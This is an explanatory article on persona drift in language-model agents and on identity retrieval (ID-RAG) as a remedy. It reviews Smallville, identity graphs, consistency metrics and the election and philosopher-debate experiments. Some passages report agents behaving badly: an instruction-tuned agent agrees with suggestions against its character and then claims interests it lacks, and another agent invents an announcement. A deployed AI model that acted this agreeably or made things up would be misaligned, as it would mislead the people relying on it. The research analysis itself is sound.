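# Identity retrieval for language model personas, and whether it prevents drift in long interactions

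## Assigned personas and what counts as drift

A persona is an identity that someone assigns to a language model to speak and act from. It can be a character, a role, a set of beliefs or a doctrine. Researchers use personas to simulate patients, students and voters, but a model often stops behaving like its persona as an interaction grows longer.

Suppose a researcher builds a simulated village out of agents, which are language models that software calls repeatedly so that they can take actions as well as answer. One agent is assigned the persona of Ruth, a blunt 61-year-old dairy farmer who distrusts consultants and opposes the county's plan to run a bypass through her lower field. For the first dozen exchanges, the agent argues like Ruth. Then a simulated engineer starts visiting. By the fortieth exchange, although nobody has edited the persona, the agent is thanking him for his thoughtful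 perspective and offering to chair a working group on the route, in courteous paragraphs that don't sound like Ruth.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, define persona drift as a progressive divergence of the model's behaviour from its assigned role. One proposed remedy, identity retrieval, is to store the persona outside the conversation, search that store before every action, and add the relevant parts to the model's context. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, proposed a version that searches a graph of the agent's beliefs, traits and values. Does retrieving the persona at each step keep the agent faithful to it?

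### How a model comes to have a persona

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the whole transcript, including the latest turns, each time it requests a reply. This transcript is the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can even make up earlier assistant turns that the company's model, Claude, never produced. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers store the transcript for a few minutes between requests, but the model still depends on that text.

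Developers usually put the persona in the system prompt, a privileged block of instructions that comes before the conversation. Anthropic's recent models also let developers add a system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt.

In an ordinary chat, the persona's text stays in the model's context, so Ruth's description is still there word for word at the fortieth exchange. But its share of the context shrinks as the chat grows. A 200-word persona is 10% of a 2,000-word context and 0.5% of a 40,000-word one. The rest is filled with other people's opinions and the agent's own earlier lines, good and bad. Experiments are needed to show whether this change alone makes a model follow its persona less closely.

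When an agent runs for a long time, however, its record of what it has seen and done, called episodic memory, can grow longer than a model can usefully read. At each step, the software therefore assembles a new text, called working memory, from the current situation and a few items from episodic memory. The persona can be missing from this text because the software may not select it.

### Searching by likeness and by relation

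The usual tool for such selection is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software turns the current situation into a query, scores the items in a store against it, copies the best few into the context, and then prompts the model for an answer. The store usually holds knowledge about the outside world, such as manuals or news reports, but in identity retrieval it holds a description of the agent.

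Scoring needs some measure of likeness in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an engineer unrolls a map, and the embedding of that situation is (1, 0). Ruth's distrust of consultants has the embedding (4, 3), and her breakfast has (0, 2). The distrust scores 4/5, or 0.8, and the breakfast scores 0, so the software retrieves the distrust. The method is weaker on traits of manner, such as bluntness. Bluntness affects nearly everything Ruth might say, but a sentence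 about it may not resemble a sentence about maps.

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triplet of two items and the relation that joins them. Platnick and colleagues give the example (Alice, is_politically, Conservative), from a simulated candidate for mayor. Software can retrieve every fact of one kind, such as everything Alice values, whether or not the wording resembles the current situation. It can also follow links from one fact to connected facts.

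### One memory for events and identity

Identity retrieval is meant to repair a design from April 2023. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran 25 agents for two game days in Smallville, a small simulated town, using the model behind ChatGPT. They wrote a paragraph about each agent. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, then his wife and son, then what he thinks of the neighbours. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory in the agent's memory stream, a list of time-stamped sentences. Everything the agent later perceived or did went into the same list. For Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, that included setting out the pastries and noticing an empty refrigerator.

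The full stream would not fit into the context, and Park and colleagues expected it to distract the model in any case. So the software scored every memory and passed on the top ones, as many as would fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Before adding the three, the software rescales each so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

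That rescaling can rank a persona's defining memories below recent, minor ones. A memory that hasn't been retrieved for 48 hours keeps about 79 percent of its raw recency, but if it is the stalest in the stream, rescaling sets its recency to 0, while a memory from a minute ago gets 1. As a made-up example, if Ruth lived in such a town, her seed memory of opposing the bypass might score 0 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.6 for relevance, for a total of 1.3. Her memory of having just told the engineer that his drawings looked sensible might score 1, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.1. The polite remark would rank higher, and because retrieval resets the clock, it would count as fresh next time too. This does no harm if the prompt has room for both memories, but it starts to matter when the stream is long and many recent remarks compete for the space. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*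 (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

The agents also developed a view of themselves from what they did. Two or three times a game day, the model read the latest 100 records, generated questions about them, retrieved relevant memories and wrote conclusions, for instance that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Park and colleagues call this process reflection. The conclusions were added to the stream with the other records.

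To write the short self-description that opened many of an agent's prompts, the software searched the stream for the agent's "core characteristics", daily occupation and feelings about recent progress, then had the model summarise the results. The agent's name, age and a few innate traits ("friendly, outgoing, hospitable" for John's son Eddy) went into the description unchanged. Park and colleagues intended the rest to be changeable, and expected both the summary and the agent's behaviour to evolve as the stream filled with experience.

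The design succeeded in producing believable characters. A hundred people ranked interview answers from the full system, from stripped-down versions and from human crowdworkers playing the same agents. On TrueSkill, a rating system from competitive gaming, the full system scored 29.89, the crowdworkers 22.95, and the version with no access to the memory stream 21.21. But the raters judged how believable the answers were at the end of two game days, not whether each agent was still the person described in its opening paragraph.

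While Isabella, an agent in the Smallville simulation, was planning a Valentine's Day party, other agents proposed a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspected instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and, as a side effect, makes it agreeable. Platnick and colleagues attribute drift in general to the architecture. When identity and events share one store, trivial recent memories can overshadow the traits that matter, and the growing record dilutes them. Isabella's case fits both explanations, since an agreeable model accepts the suggestions and her memory stream may then return them as evidence of who she is. The Smallville run had no comparison that could separate the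 two explanations. They call for different fixes, because a better store would do little for an overly agreeable model.

### The assistant underneath, and the user opposite

Park and colleagues noticed a second effect of the same training. Mei Lin would greet her husband formally, ask politely about his day and end with "It was good talking to you as always." She sounds more like the default assistant than a wife. The default assistant is the character a model has when nobody assigns it another.

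According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to play many characters by training on next-word prediction. Developers then train it further, on curated conversations and human feedback among other things, to play one in particular, a helpful, honest and harmless AI Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) likewise treat the Assistant as one of many characters the model can simulate, and say that later training draws it out and refines it.

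This has left "persona drift" with two meanings that can conflict. Lu and colleagues use it for a model that leaves the default assistant and slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour. They track this movement in the model's internal activity, along a line from role-played characters to the Assistant. When the agent playing Ruth lapses into committee prose, it has drifted from its assigned persona but has probably moved closer to the Assistant on that line. The literature does not always distinguish the two meanings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as movement away from the personality the provider specified and cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues as an example. Leins and colleagues cite the same experiment for drift away from an assigned role. For identity retrieval, the relevant drift is any departure from the assigned persona,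 whether toward the Assistant or away from it.

A second confusion is about whose persona is in the store. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey, separates role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalisation, where it belongs to the user. A shop's chatbot that looks up a customer's shoe size is doing personalisation. It may use the same embeddings and the same kind of graph, but it needs no character of its own, so even flawless lookups are not evidence that retrieval would help Ruth. The two overlap when someone builds an agent to stand in for a real person, as Platnick and colleagues hope to do from people's digital traces, because data about the person then becomes the agent's own persona.

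### What "faithful" can mean

When asked at the fortieth exchange where it stands on the bypass, the agent may well answer that it is a dairy farmer and has always been against it, then offer again one turn later to chair the working group. It succeeds at recall, which is stating facts about the persona when asked, but fails at enactment, which is speaking and acting as the persona without being asked about it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found the same split in simulated students, who kept describing themselves in the same way while their behaviour in unscripted talk drifted.

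Freedom from self-contradiction is a further sense, and it is easy to mistake for enactment. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, give the two separate formulas. Both rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Write J(x, y) = 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if not. For a persona prompt P and an agent's lines r₁ to r_T,

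prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t), summed over all lines

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T−1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed from the second line on, with the minimum over all earlier lines i

The second measure is strict because it takes the minimum, so a line scores 0 if it clashes with even one earlier line. Suppose Ruth speaks ten lines about the bypass, five against it and then five in favour. Prompt-to-line consistency is 5/10. Nine lines have earlier lines to clash with, and only the second to fifth lines clash with none, so line-to-line consistency is 4/9. If the agent instead favours the bypass in every line, line-to-line consistency is 1, because the agent never contradicts itself, but prompt-to-line consistency is 0.

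Abdulhai and colleagues add a third measure, which is similar to recall. They write questions about the persona and infer the answers from the dialogue so far, rather than asking the agent. A simulated patient with social anxiety who starts speaking enthusiastically about large gatherings would lose points, even if no single line openly contradicted the persona.

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) have a persona rate its own traits once, then correlate those ratings with its choices in set scenarios and its open-ended responses. This tests whether self-description and behaviour agree, but the two could agree while both differ from the assigned persona. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) divide identity into identifiability, continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery.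 Several of their probes test recall by having the agent say who it is.

For identity retrieval, the difference between recalling facts about a persona and acting in character is critical. Once the software has copied facts about Ruth into the context, the model can easily answer questions about her because the answers are there. The claim that the model, playing Ruth, will also turn the engineer away is larger and needs its own evidence.

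Proposals for preventing drift differ in where they keep the persona. Identity retrieval keeps it in a store and fetches the relevant parts before each action. A second approach keeps the whole persona in the prompt, so retrieval cannot miss any of it, and if necessary inserts the full text again as the conversation grows, which is known as reinjection. A third builds the persona into the model itself, by further training or by changing the model's internal workings, so that the persona depends less on the context.

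## The case for retrieving the persona, and how it is done

Platnick and colleagues argue that the Smallville agents' single memory stream has two faults besides letting recent events crowd out the persona. One agent's mistakes can spread to the others as accepted truths, and it is hard to find out what an agent believes about itself or why it acted. They propose ID-RAG as a remedy for all three.

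An example from their experiments shows how a persona changes when it has no store of its own. Bob is a progressive candidate for mayor in a simulated town. His written persona is 14 sentences about modernising cities, and it includes his preference for technological progress over environmental sustainability. In the standard design, the software retrieves memories at each step and has the model summarise who Bob is. In one summary, Bob has preferred "the structured logic of machines and systems" to human relationships from a young age. Nothing in the written persona mentions his childhood. The detail presumably came from a backstory that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had written by expanding the persona. It fits Bob well enough, but the agent is now acting on a summary that includes a detail added to his persona.

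There is less evidence that errors spread. Park and colleagues saw agents embellish. Isabella, the café worker, told an interviewer that Sam Moore, who was running for mayor, would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had never discussed one. If she had told her customers, each of them would have stored it as something they had heard. But of 453 answers about whether one agent knew another, Park and colleagues found only six that were made up, and every agent who claimed to know about Sam's candidacy or the Valentine's party had heard about it. A separate store for the persona wouldn't stop a rumour about Sam, because the rumour would still go into episodic memory. The store could only protect what the agent holds about itself, for instance by keeping a record of Isabella's original interests after she had persuaded herself that she liked literature.

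The complaint about inspection is easier to accept. In Smallville, each reflection kept pointers to the memories behind it, so a researcher could trace a single conclusion, but the persona as a whole was scattered through the memory stream. A graph of 16 facts, by contrast, fits on half a page. Platnick and colleagues go further and say that users can inspect the reasoning behind an agent's behaviour, but users can inspect only the facts that the software supplied, which the model may have ignored.

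Another argument for retrieval is that an agent's working memory is limited. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, introduced Concordia, the Google DeepMind simulation library that Platnick and colleagues later used. They compare an agent's working memory to a person's. Constantly rehearsing a routine there would take up room that other tasks need, so it makes sense to store the routine elsewhere and retrieve it when it applies. They also warn that a routine stored as text is fragile, because the agent may fail to recall it. Both points also apply to a persona.

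Platnick and colleagues also appeal to psychology, where researchers distinguish memory for events from memory for general facts and for oneself. The analogy is limited because, in a language model, the separation lasts only until the software assembles the prompt, which puts the persona and the day's events back into one text.

### The loop in eight steps

An agent with ID-RAG goes through eight steps each time it acts. Leaving out the subscripts for time, and using Ruth, the farmer who opposes the bypass, they are:

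1. o = observe(E). The agent receives an observation o from its environment E. The engineer has unrolled a map on Ruth's kitchen table.
2. R = σ(M, o). A scoring function σ selects the most relevant records R from episodic memory M, such as the engineer's last two visits.
3. WM = compose(o, R). The software combines the observation and the records into the working memory WM.
4. q = ω(WM). A function ω, which can be a language model, turns the working memory into a search query q.
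5. K = retrieve(C, q). The software searches the identity graph C and gets back a set of facts K, for instance that Ruth distrusts consultants.
6. WM′ = WM ⊕ K. The software merges those facts into the working memory. The symbol ⊕ stands for this merging of text.
7. A = Π(WM′). The language model Π reads the enlarged working memory and produces the action A.
8. C_new = update(C, o, M, A). Optionally, the software revises the graph in light of what has happened.

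The Smallville agents already did most of this. The new parts are the separate graph C and the steps that search it, merge in the results and revise it.

The order of the steps matters because the query comes from working memory, which comes partly from episodic memory. Suppose the last five records are all about the working group on the route. A model asked which parts of Ruth's persona apply may search for her committee experience and not her opposition to the road. The persona is unchanged in the graph, but the records that caused the agent to drift also help determine what the software retrieves.

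The graph's nodes are beliefs, traits, values, preferences and goals. Its edges are relations between them, which can concern time, cause, attributes or categories. Each element has a text description and, if the designer wants one, an embedding. To search the graph, the software scores every element v against the query and keeps the best k:

K₀ = the k elements v of C with the highest relevance(q, v)

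The relevance score can be the cosine similarity of two embeddings or, if the query consists of keywords or relations, a test of whether they match. The software can then expand the result by adding the neighbourhood N_r(v) of each element it kept, which is everything within r links of it:

K = K₀ together with N_r(v) for every v in K₀

Expansion finds facts that don't resemble the situation. Suppose Ruth's graph contains (Ruth, opposes, bypass), (bypass, would_cross, lower field) and (Ruth's father, drained, lower field), and that searching with the engineer's map at k = 1 returns only the bypass. Ruth and the lower field are one link from the bypass, and her father is two links away. Nothing on the map suggests that he drained the field, but that fact gives the agent a personal reason to refuse.

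But this kind of search is poorly suited to an identity graph, where nearly everything links directly to the agent's own node. Ruth is one link from the bypass, so with r = 2 the software fetches nearly everything in her graph, including her father and how she takes her tea. To benefit from expansion without fetching the whole persona, a designer has to stop it from passing through the agent's node or build a graph in which beliefs link to other beliefs.

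In the last step before the merge, the software turns the facts into sentences. It can use fixed templates, a model trained to describe graphs, or a general language model that summarises what the search found.

### What Platnick and colleagues built

The version that Platnick and colleagues tested is simpler. It searches the persona without embeddings, and they describe no neighbourhood expansion. Alice, the conservative candidate, has a graph of 17 nodes and 16 edges, which is consistent with every fact linking directly to Alice's name. In such a graph, following one link from any fact reaches only Alice, and following two reaches every other fact.

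At each decision, a language model reads a summary of the agent's situation and writes a search strategy in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The strategy names high-priority and medium-priority relation types, plus some keywords. The prompt lists nine relation types, including profession, values, believes and led_project. It also contains rules written for this election. The model should prioritize values and beliefs if the situation mentions pollution, and political leaning and values if it mentions the campaign. A final rule requires the model to include profession and political leaning every time, although the sample answer in the same prompt omits both.

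The software then searches the graph, which it stores with the Python library NetworkX. It first takes every triplet with a high-priority relation, then those with a medium-priority relation until it reaches a set number. It uses the keywords only if it has found no triplets. Templates turn each triplet into a sentence, so (Alice, is_politically, Conservative) becomes "Alice is politically Conservative."

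Much of the judgement about relevance is therefore made in advance, when someone writes the rules by hand and decides, for example, that talk of pollution calls for values and beliefs. A designer who moved Alice from a mayoral race to a hospital ward would have to write new rules, and probably new relation types.

The retrieved sentences go into a prompt that Concordia assembles from components, each a short text about one aspect of the agent, such as its plan or its latest observations. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed these components around three questions that, according to the political scientists March and Olsen, people act as if they were answering: "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?", and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In a standard Concordia agent, the answer to the second question is the same kind of summary from memory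 that the Smallville agents used, but ID-RAG draws most of that answer from a different source.

In practice, the retrieved facts replace part of the agent's prompt, although the formula WM ⊕ K suggests that they are added to what the agent would have read anyway. According to *Human-AI Agents Enabled with ID-RAG*, the code release from Flybits, where several of the researchers work, the retrieved triplets replace the block headed "identity characteristics". Only things that change, such as the agent's feelings about recent progress, still come from memory. If the search misses a fact, the agent has no general self-description to fall back on. It may still find the fact in episodic memory, where the software stored the backstory that GPT-4.1 wrote from the persona, so the two stores are less separate than the design implies.

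Platnick and colleagues left two parts of their proposal for later. They did not build the graph update, so Alice's persona stays fixed for the whole run. They also did not build a check that would compare each proposed action with the graph and block any that contradicted it. They tested only retrieval and the enlarged prompt, so nothing stops the model from acting out of character after it reads that prompt.

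### One retrieval by hand

A small example shows what this search does well and badly. The six facts below come from Alice's written persona, but the graph itself is invented:

- (Alice, profession, urban planner)
- (Alice, is_politically, Conservative)
- (Alice, values, historical preservation)
- (Alice, believes, new technology should arrive gradually)
- (Alice, has_experience_in, heritage districts)
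- (Alice, led_project, community sustainability programmes)

Dorothy, a voter, stops Alice outside the polling station and asks what she would do about pollution in the river. The model reads a summary of this situation. It applies the pollution rule, remembers to include profession and political leaning, and writes this strategy:

```
{
  "high_priority": ["values", "believes", "profession", "is_politically"],
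  "medium_priority": ["has_experience_in"],
  "keywords": ["environment", "sustainability"]
}
```

Suppose the software may return five triplets. Four have a high-priority relation, so it takes those first, and Alice's experience in heritage districts fills the last place. The templates turn the five triplets into sentences, and the model that chooses Alice's action reads something like this:

> Identity characteristics: Alice values historical preservation. Alice believes new technology should arrive gradually. Alice is an urban planner. Alice is politically Conservative. Alice has experience in heritage districts.
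>
> Feeling about recent progress in life: hopeful, but tired of campaigning.
>
> Current plan: talk to voters until the polls close.
>
> Observation: Dorothy asks what Alice would do about pollution in the river.
>
> What does Alice do next?

The search returned five of the six facts but missed the one that best answers Dorothy. The missing fact is that Alice has run sustainability programmes, which in the original persona include recycling and public parks. The strategy doesn't include led_project, so the software never fetches that triplet. The keyword "sustainability" would have matched it, but the software uses keywords only when it has found nothing else. The agent will probably still answer in character, as a cautious conservative, but it will have to make up an environmental record or answer without one.

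The formal method might have done better here. If the software embedded Dorothy's question and ranked all six facts by cosine similarity, the sustainability programmes would probably come near the top. With k = 2, though, the same search might drop Alice's politics, because "Conservative" has little to do with a dirty river. Selecting by relation type is good for getting certain kinds of fact into every prompt, whatever the conversation is about, while embeddings are better at finding the fact a question calls for. A designer could combine the two by fetching a few fixed relations every time and filling the remaining places by similarity.

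### Where the graph comes from

Platnick and colleagues wrote the identity graphs for Alice and Bob by hand. They call such a graph a Chronicle, and their larger plan is for software to learn it from data about a real person or organisation. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Human AI Agents*, mentions modelling employees and businesses.

*Perspective-Aware AI in Extended Reality* (Platnick, Gruener and colleagues, 2025) outlines how this would work. Software collects a person's texts, images and social interactions, converts them into embeddings, divides them into periods, and describes each period with a fixed vocabulary of concepts such as emotion and location. Other programs can then query the resulting Chronicle. In the paper's demonstration, a virtual-reality user asks to see their credit card spending displayed on the table in front of them. A language model turns the request into triplets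 such as (situation_1, has_target_entity, credit_card). The software compares these with the embeddings of the Chronicle's nodes, then writes a database query for the amounts. This method is closer to the formal one than the search used in the election experiments.

A Chronicle of this kind would be much richer than Alice's graph. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, define it as a sequence of smaller graphs in order of time:

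C = ⟨G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ⟩

Each G describes one situation in the person's life, including who was there, where it was, what they were doing and how they felt. The software can merge the sequence into a single graph, in which every fact keeps its date and a pointer to the message or photograph it came from. If the person changed their mind about a road, the graph would contain both opinions, and a search would have to select the one the agent should voice. This problem did not arise in the experiments because Alice's graph is a single undated description.

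The case for searching is strongest for a large Chronicle. Any prompt can hold sixteen facts, but it may not have room for years of dated situations. Privacy is another reason to be selective. Khanzadeh and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist checking drug interactions, who doesn't need the patient's psychiatric notes. They propose a protocol that would release only the smallest part of a Chronicle that answers a request, given who is asking and why. The protocol is meant for other people's agents querying a Chronicle, but selective retrieval would also limit what an agent standing in for a real person could reveal, because the agent would read only part of the Chronicle.

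But learning the graph is hard. Shin, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling*, tested how well language models can reconstruct one. Real people don't label their lives with triplets, so the researchers started with the graphs. They generated graphs for 75 situations in the life of a fictional marketing analyst, Elise Navarro, and had a language model write emails, chats and calendar entries to fit each one. Then they gave three other models only this material, 225 items, and asked them to reconstruct the graphs.

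They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of predicted triplets that are correct with the share of true triplets that the model found. A perfect score is 1. After seeing three solved examples similar to each case, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.62 when near matches in meaning counted as correct and 0.32 when only exact matches did. Without examples, it scored 0.29 and 0.03. All three models did worse on emotions than on observable facts such as who was present and where.

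These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between observable facts and inner states is a concern for identity retrieval, which needs a person's values and beliefs. Shin and colleagues didn't test values or beliefs, which are no easier to observe than emotions. If the software gets a value wrong when it builds the graph, retrieval will return the same mistake at every step.

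### Retrieving a fixed doctrine

None of these difficulties arises if the persona is a published doctrine. *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) adapts ID-RAG for agents that play philosophers. Students read the agents' debates to practise moral reasoning, so an agent playing Kant has to keep arguing as Kant would. The designers worried that agents left to themselves tend to end up agreeing or arguing in circles.

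In one line-up, agents playing Kant and Aquinas face agents playing Mill and Bentham over the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each team first agrees on a position. A neutral moderator then questions each agent about weak points in its reasoning before the two teams debate.

Each agent has a graph of beliefs and values, with 34 nodes on average. A certainty value γ, between 0 and 1, shows how firmly the agent holds each belief. About six core beliefs per agent have γ = 1, which marks them as immutable. The system also searches a database of philosophical texts, such as Kant's *Groundwork*. A separate module stores the weaknesses of each opposing school, so that an agent can attack utilitarianism, for example, without mixing notes on it into its own beliefs.

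The main addition to ID-RAG is a filter between retrieval and the prompt. Each agent has a list N of ideas that its doctrine rules out. Kant's includes "REJECT: Reducing morality to calculation". The software removes any retrieved fact f that conflicts with the list and merges the rest into the working memory:

WM′ = WM ⊕ (K \ {f ∈ K : f ⊨ n for some n in N})

The backslash means "without". In logic, f ⊨ n normally means that n follows from f, so the formula makes sense if n stands for the forbidden idea (here, that morality reduces to calculation) and not for the order to reject it. The formula doesn't use the certainty values, so a belief with γ = 0.6 goes through the same filter as one with γ = 1.

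Suppose a student asks the Kant agent whether to pull the lever, and the search returns three facts (this example is invented):

- f₁: Never treat a person merely as a means.
- f₂: An act has moral worth when the agent does it from duty.
- f₃: The right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness.

The third, f₃, comes from a passage describing a view Kant goes on to reject. The search returned it because it closely resembles a question about saving five people. Since f₃ defines morality as adding up happiness, the filter deletes it, and the formula reduces to WM′ = WM ⊕ {f₁, f₂}. Without the filter, the model might have treated f₃ as one of Kant's own beliefs.

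How well this works depends on how the software recognises a conflict, and Masłowski and Chudziak describe that step only as constraint checking. A filter that compared wording would delete the sentence "Morality cannot be reduced to calculation", which is good Kantian doctrine, because it shares most of its words with the forbidden idea. A language model acting as the judge would probably keep it, but this would require another call for each fact.

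The filter also covers less than Masłowski and Chudziak describe. They write that it filters the working memory, but in their formula it applies only to K, the retrieved facts. If the Mill agent has just argued that five lives outweigh one, his argument stays in the working memory as part of the debate, because the Kant agent needs it in order to respond. The pressure to agree comes from this unfiltered part of the prompt.

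The filter also doesn't check the model's output. After reading only f₁ and f₂, the model can still write that Kant would pull the lever because five is more than one. It learned about utilitarianism in training, and deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. Catching such an answer would require checking the output before it enters the debate, similar to the check on actions that Platnick and colleagues proposed but did not build.

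### Storing a role

Platnick and colleagues suggest that the same method could keep an agent to the requirements of a job. Their example is a fire control station, where the work has to follow protocol whoever is on duty. The graph would contain the role's protocols and limits, and any agent assigned to the station would retrieve from it before acting. Agents could still differ in conversational style and secondary goals, which would belong to their own personas.

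A role is in some ways an easier case than a character because its protocols are already written down. Nobody has to infer them from emails, and an inspector can compare the graph with the manual line by line. But a missed fact is more dangerous. If the search overlooks Alice's recycling programme, a voter gets a vague answer, whereas people could die if it overlooks the rule that the operator must confirm an evacuation before releasing a gas that puts out fires by displacing oxygen. The designer would have to make the software fetch such a rule at every step, as the election prompt was meant to do with Alice's profession, so the most important rules would be a fixed block of text in every prompt rather than the result of a search.

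## What the direct tests of identity retrieval found

Only two published experiments appear to have compared agents that retrieve their persona with agents that don't. Platnick and colleagues tested ID-RAG in a simulated mayoral election, and Masłowski and Chudziak tested their adaptation of it in simulated debates between philosophers. The agents with retrieval did better in both. But the election study mainly shows that an agent does better with its persona in the prompt than without it, and the comparison in the philosopher study is based on only eight debates.

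### Election day in Riverbend

The election takes place in Riverbend, a fictional town in a scenario from the Concordia library. Alice, a conservative planner, and Bob, a progressive one, are running for mayor. Dorothy and Ellen are voters, and Charlie is assigned to spread disinformation about Alice. Each simulation covers one day in seven hourly steps, with the polls open from 11:00 to 15:00. Platnick and colleagues gave identity graphs only to the two candidates and measured only them.

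The experiment compared three versions of Alice and Bob, which differed in one block of the prompt, headed "Identity characteristics". In the baseline, a language model fills this block with a summary of the agent's memories, as in Smallville. In the full-graph condition, the block contains the whole written persona at every step. In the ID-RAG condition, it contains only the facts that the search returned for that step. All three versions start the day with the backstory that GPT-4.1 wrote in memory.

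The researchers ran each condition four times on each of three models from 2024, for 36 simulations in all. The models were GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The choice was limited because the simulation needs models that can read very long prompts, and attempts with smaller models such as Phi-3 ended in system errors.

### The recall quiz

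At every step, each candidate takes a quiz of 20 questions about itself, such as "What is your profession?" and "What types of planning methods do you prefer?" The agent answers in the first person from its current working memory. An embedding model turns this answer and the correct one, which comes from the persona, into vectors. The software then averages the cosine similarities:

recall score = (1/20) Σ cos(answer_i, correct answer_i), summed over the 20 questions

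The score is a rough measure of how closely the agent's account of itself resembles the persona's text, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent got half the questions right. For example, Alice's persona gives her 20 years of experience. "I've been doing this for two decades" is correct, but it shares few words with the persona and might score 0.6, while "I have 12 years of experience" is wrong and might score 0.9 (both scores are made up). Opposite opinions on one subject can also have similar vectors, because they use much the same vocabulary.

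The baseline agents scored around 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with Qwen. Their scores fell over the day with the two OpenAI models. By the fourth step, the ID-RAG agents outscored the baseline with all three models. The gain was largest with GPT-4o mini. At step 7, Alice scored 0.58 with ID-RAG and 0.51 without it, and Bob scored 0.60 with it and 0.52 without it. The full-graph agents also beat the baseline with every model.

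These are small gains for agents that could look up the answers. During the quiz, the ID-RAG agents could query the graph for additional facts, as Flybits also describes in its code release notes, while the baseline agents had no graph. The questions also closely match the graph, which has relation types for profession, years of experience, values, political leaning, planning approach and past projects. The quiz has at least one question on each. Over 20 questions, a gain of 0.07 adds up to 1.4 points of similarity, which an agent could get by looking up three facts if each lookup raised the score on its question by about 0.5.

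The quiz also shows little drift for retrieval to prevent. With GPT-4o mini, the baseline scores centred on 0.53 and ended at 0.51 and 0.52. If they fell steadily, they started at about 0.545 and lost about 0.03 over the day. The gap between ID-RAG and the baseline at step 7 was more than twice that loss, and the ID-RAG agents finished with higher scores than the baseline agents seem to have had at the start. Preventing a decline therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

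Four runs is also a small sample for a measure this noisy. Platnick and colleagues say the baseline scores varied a lot with all three models, and they report no significance test.

### Scoring what the agents did

The action alignment score comes closer to measuring enactment. GPT-4.1 reads the whole persona and one action, writes a sentence on how well they fit, and then scores the fit from 1 to 10. A 1 means the action contradicts the persona, a 5 means it is neutral or unrelated, and a 10 means it fits perfectly.

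Suppose Alice tells Dorothy that she would repair the old mill weir before buying any pollution sensors, then walks to the polling station and promises to replace the historic quarter with a hub for self-driving buses. The judge might score these three actions 9, 5 and 1, for an average of 5. An agent that spent the day walking around could get the same average, so the score is most informative when agents face choices that bear on their identity.

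With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Alice's actions fitted her persona consistently better with ID-RAG than in the baseline, and better still with the full graph. Platnick and colleagues show these scores in a chart but don't state the size of the gain.

Bob's alignment was generally lower than Alice's. He puts growth ahead of the environment, and much of the campaign is about the environment, so an agent that wants to please voters has a reason to abandon his views. Platnick and colleagues attribute his lower alignment partly to this conflict. They describe an improvement over the baseline when the agent was given the full graph, which supplies Bob's whole persona, after step 2 with GPT-4o and after step 4 with GPT-4o mini. They don't describe one for ID-RAG.

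Qwen's agents scored about 9 in all three conditions, yet Qwen was the worst of the three models at running the simulation, and its agents often got stuck repeating the same conversation. If Alice tells Dorothy twelve times that she wants to protect the historic quarter, the judge rates all twelve actions as in character and the average is high. An agent that does nothing else will score well with or without ID-RAG, so the measure doesn't distinguish the conditions. Platnick and colleagues also read these scores as a sign that Qwen couldn't handle the task. The gain in recall they report for Qwen comes from the same faulty simulations.

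The judging may also favour agents that have just been given their persona's text, because the judge compares each action with that text and these agents are likely to reuse its wording. "Alice hands out leaflets on cultural continuity" might score higher than "Alice hands out leaflets", even if she does the same thing in both cases. Platnick and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4.1's scores against human ones.

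There is also no result for Charlie. The study has no measure of whether his disinformation changed how Alice acted or described herself.

### Faster elections

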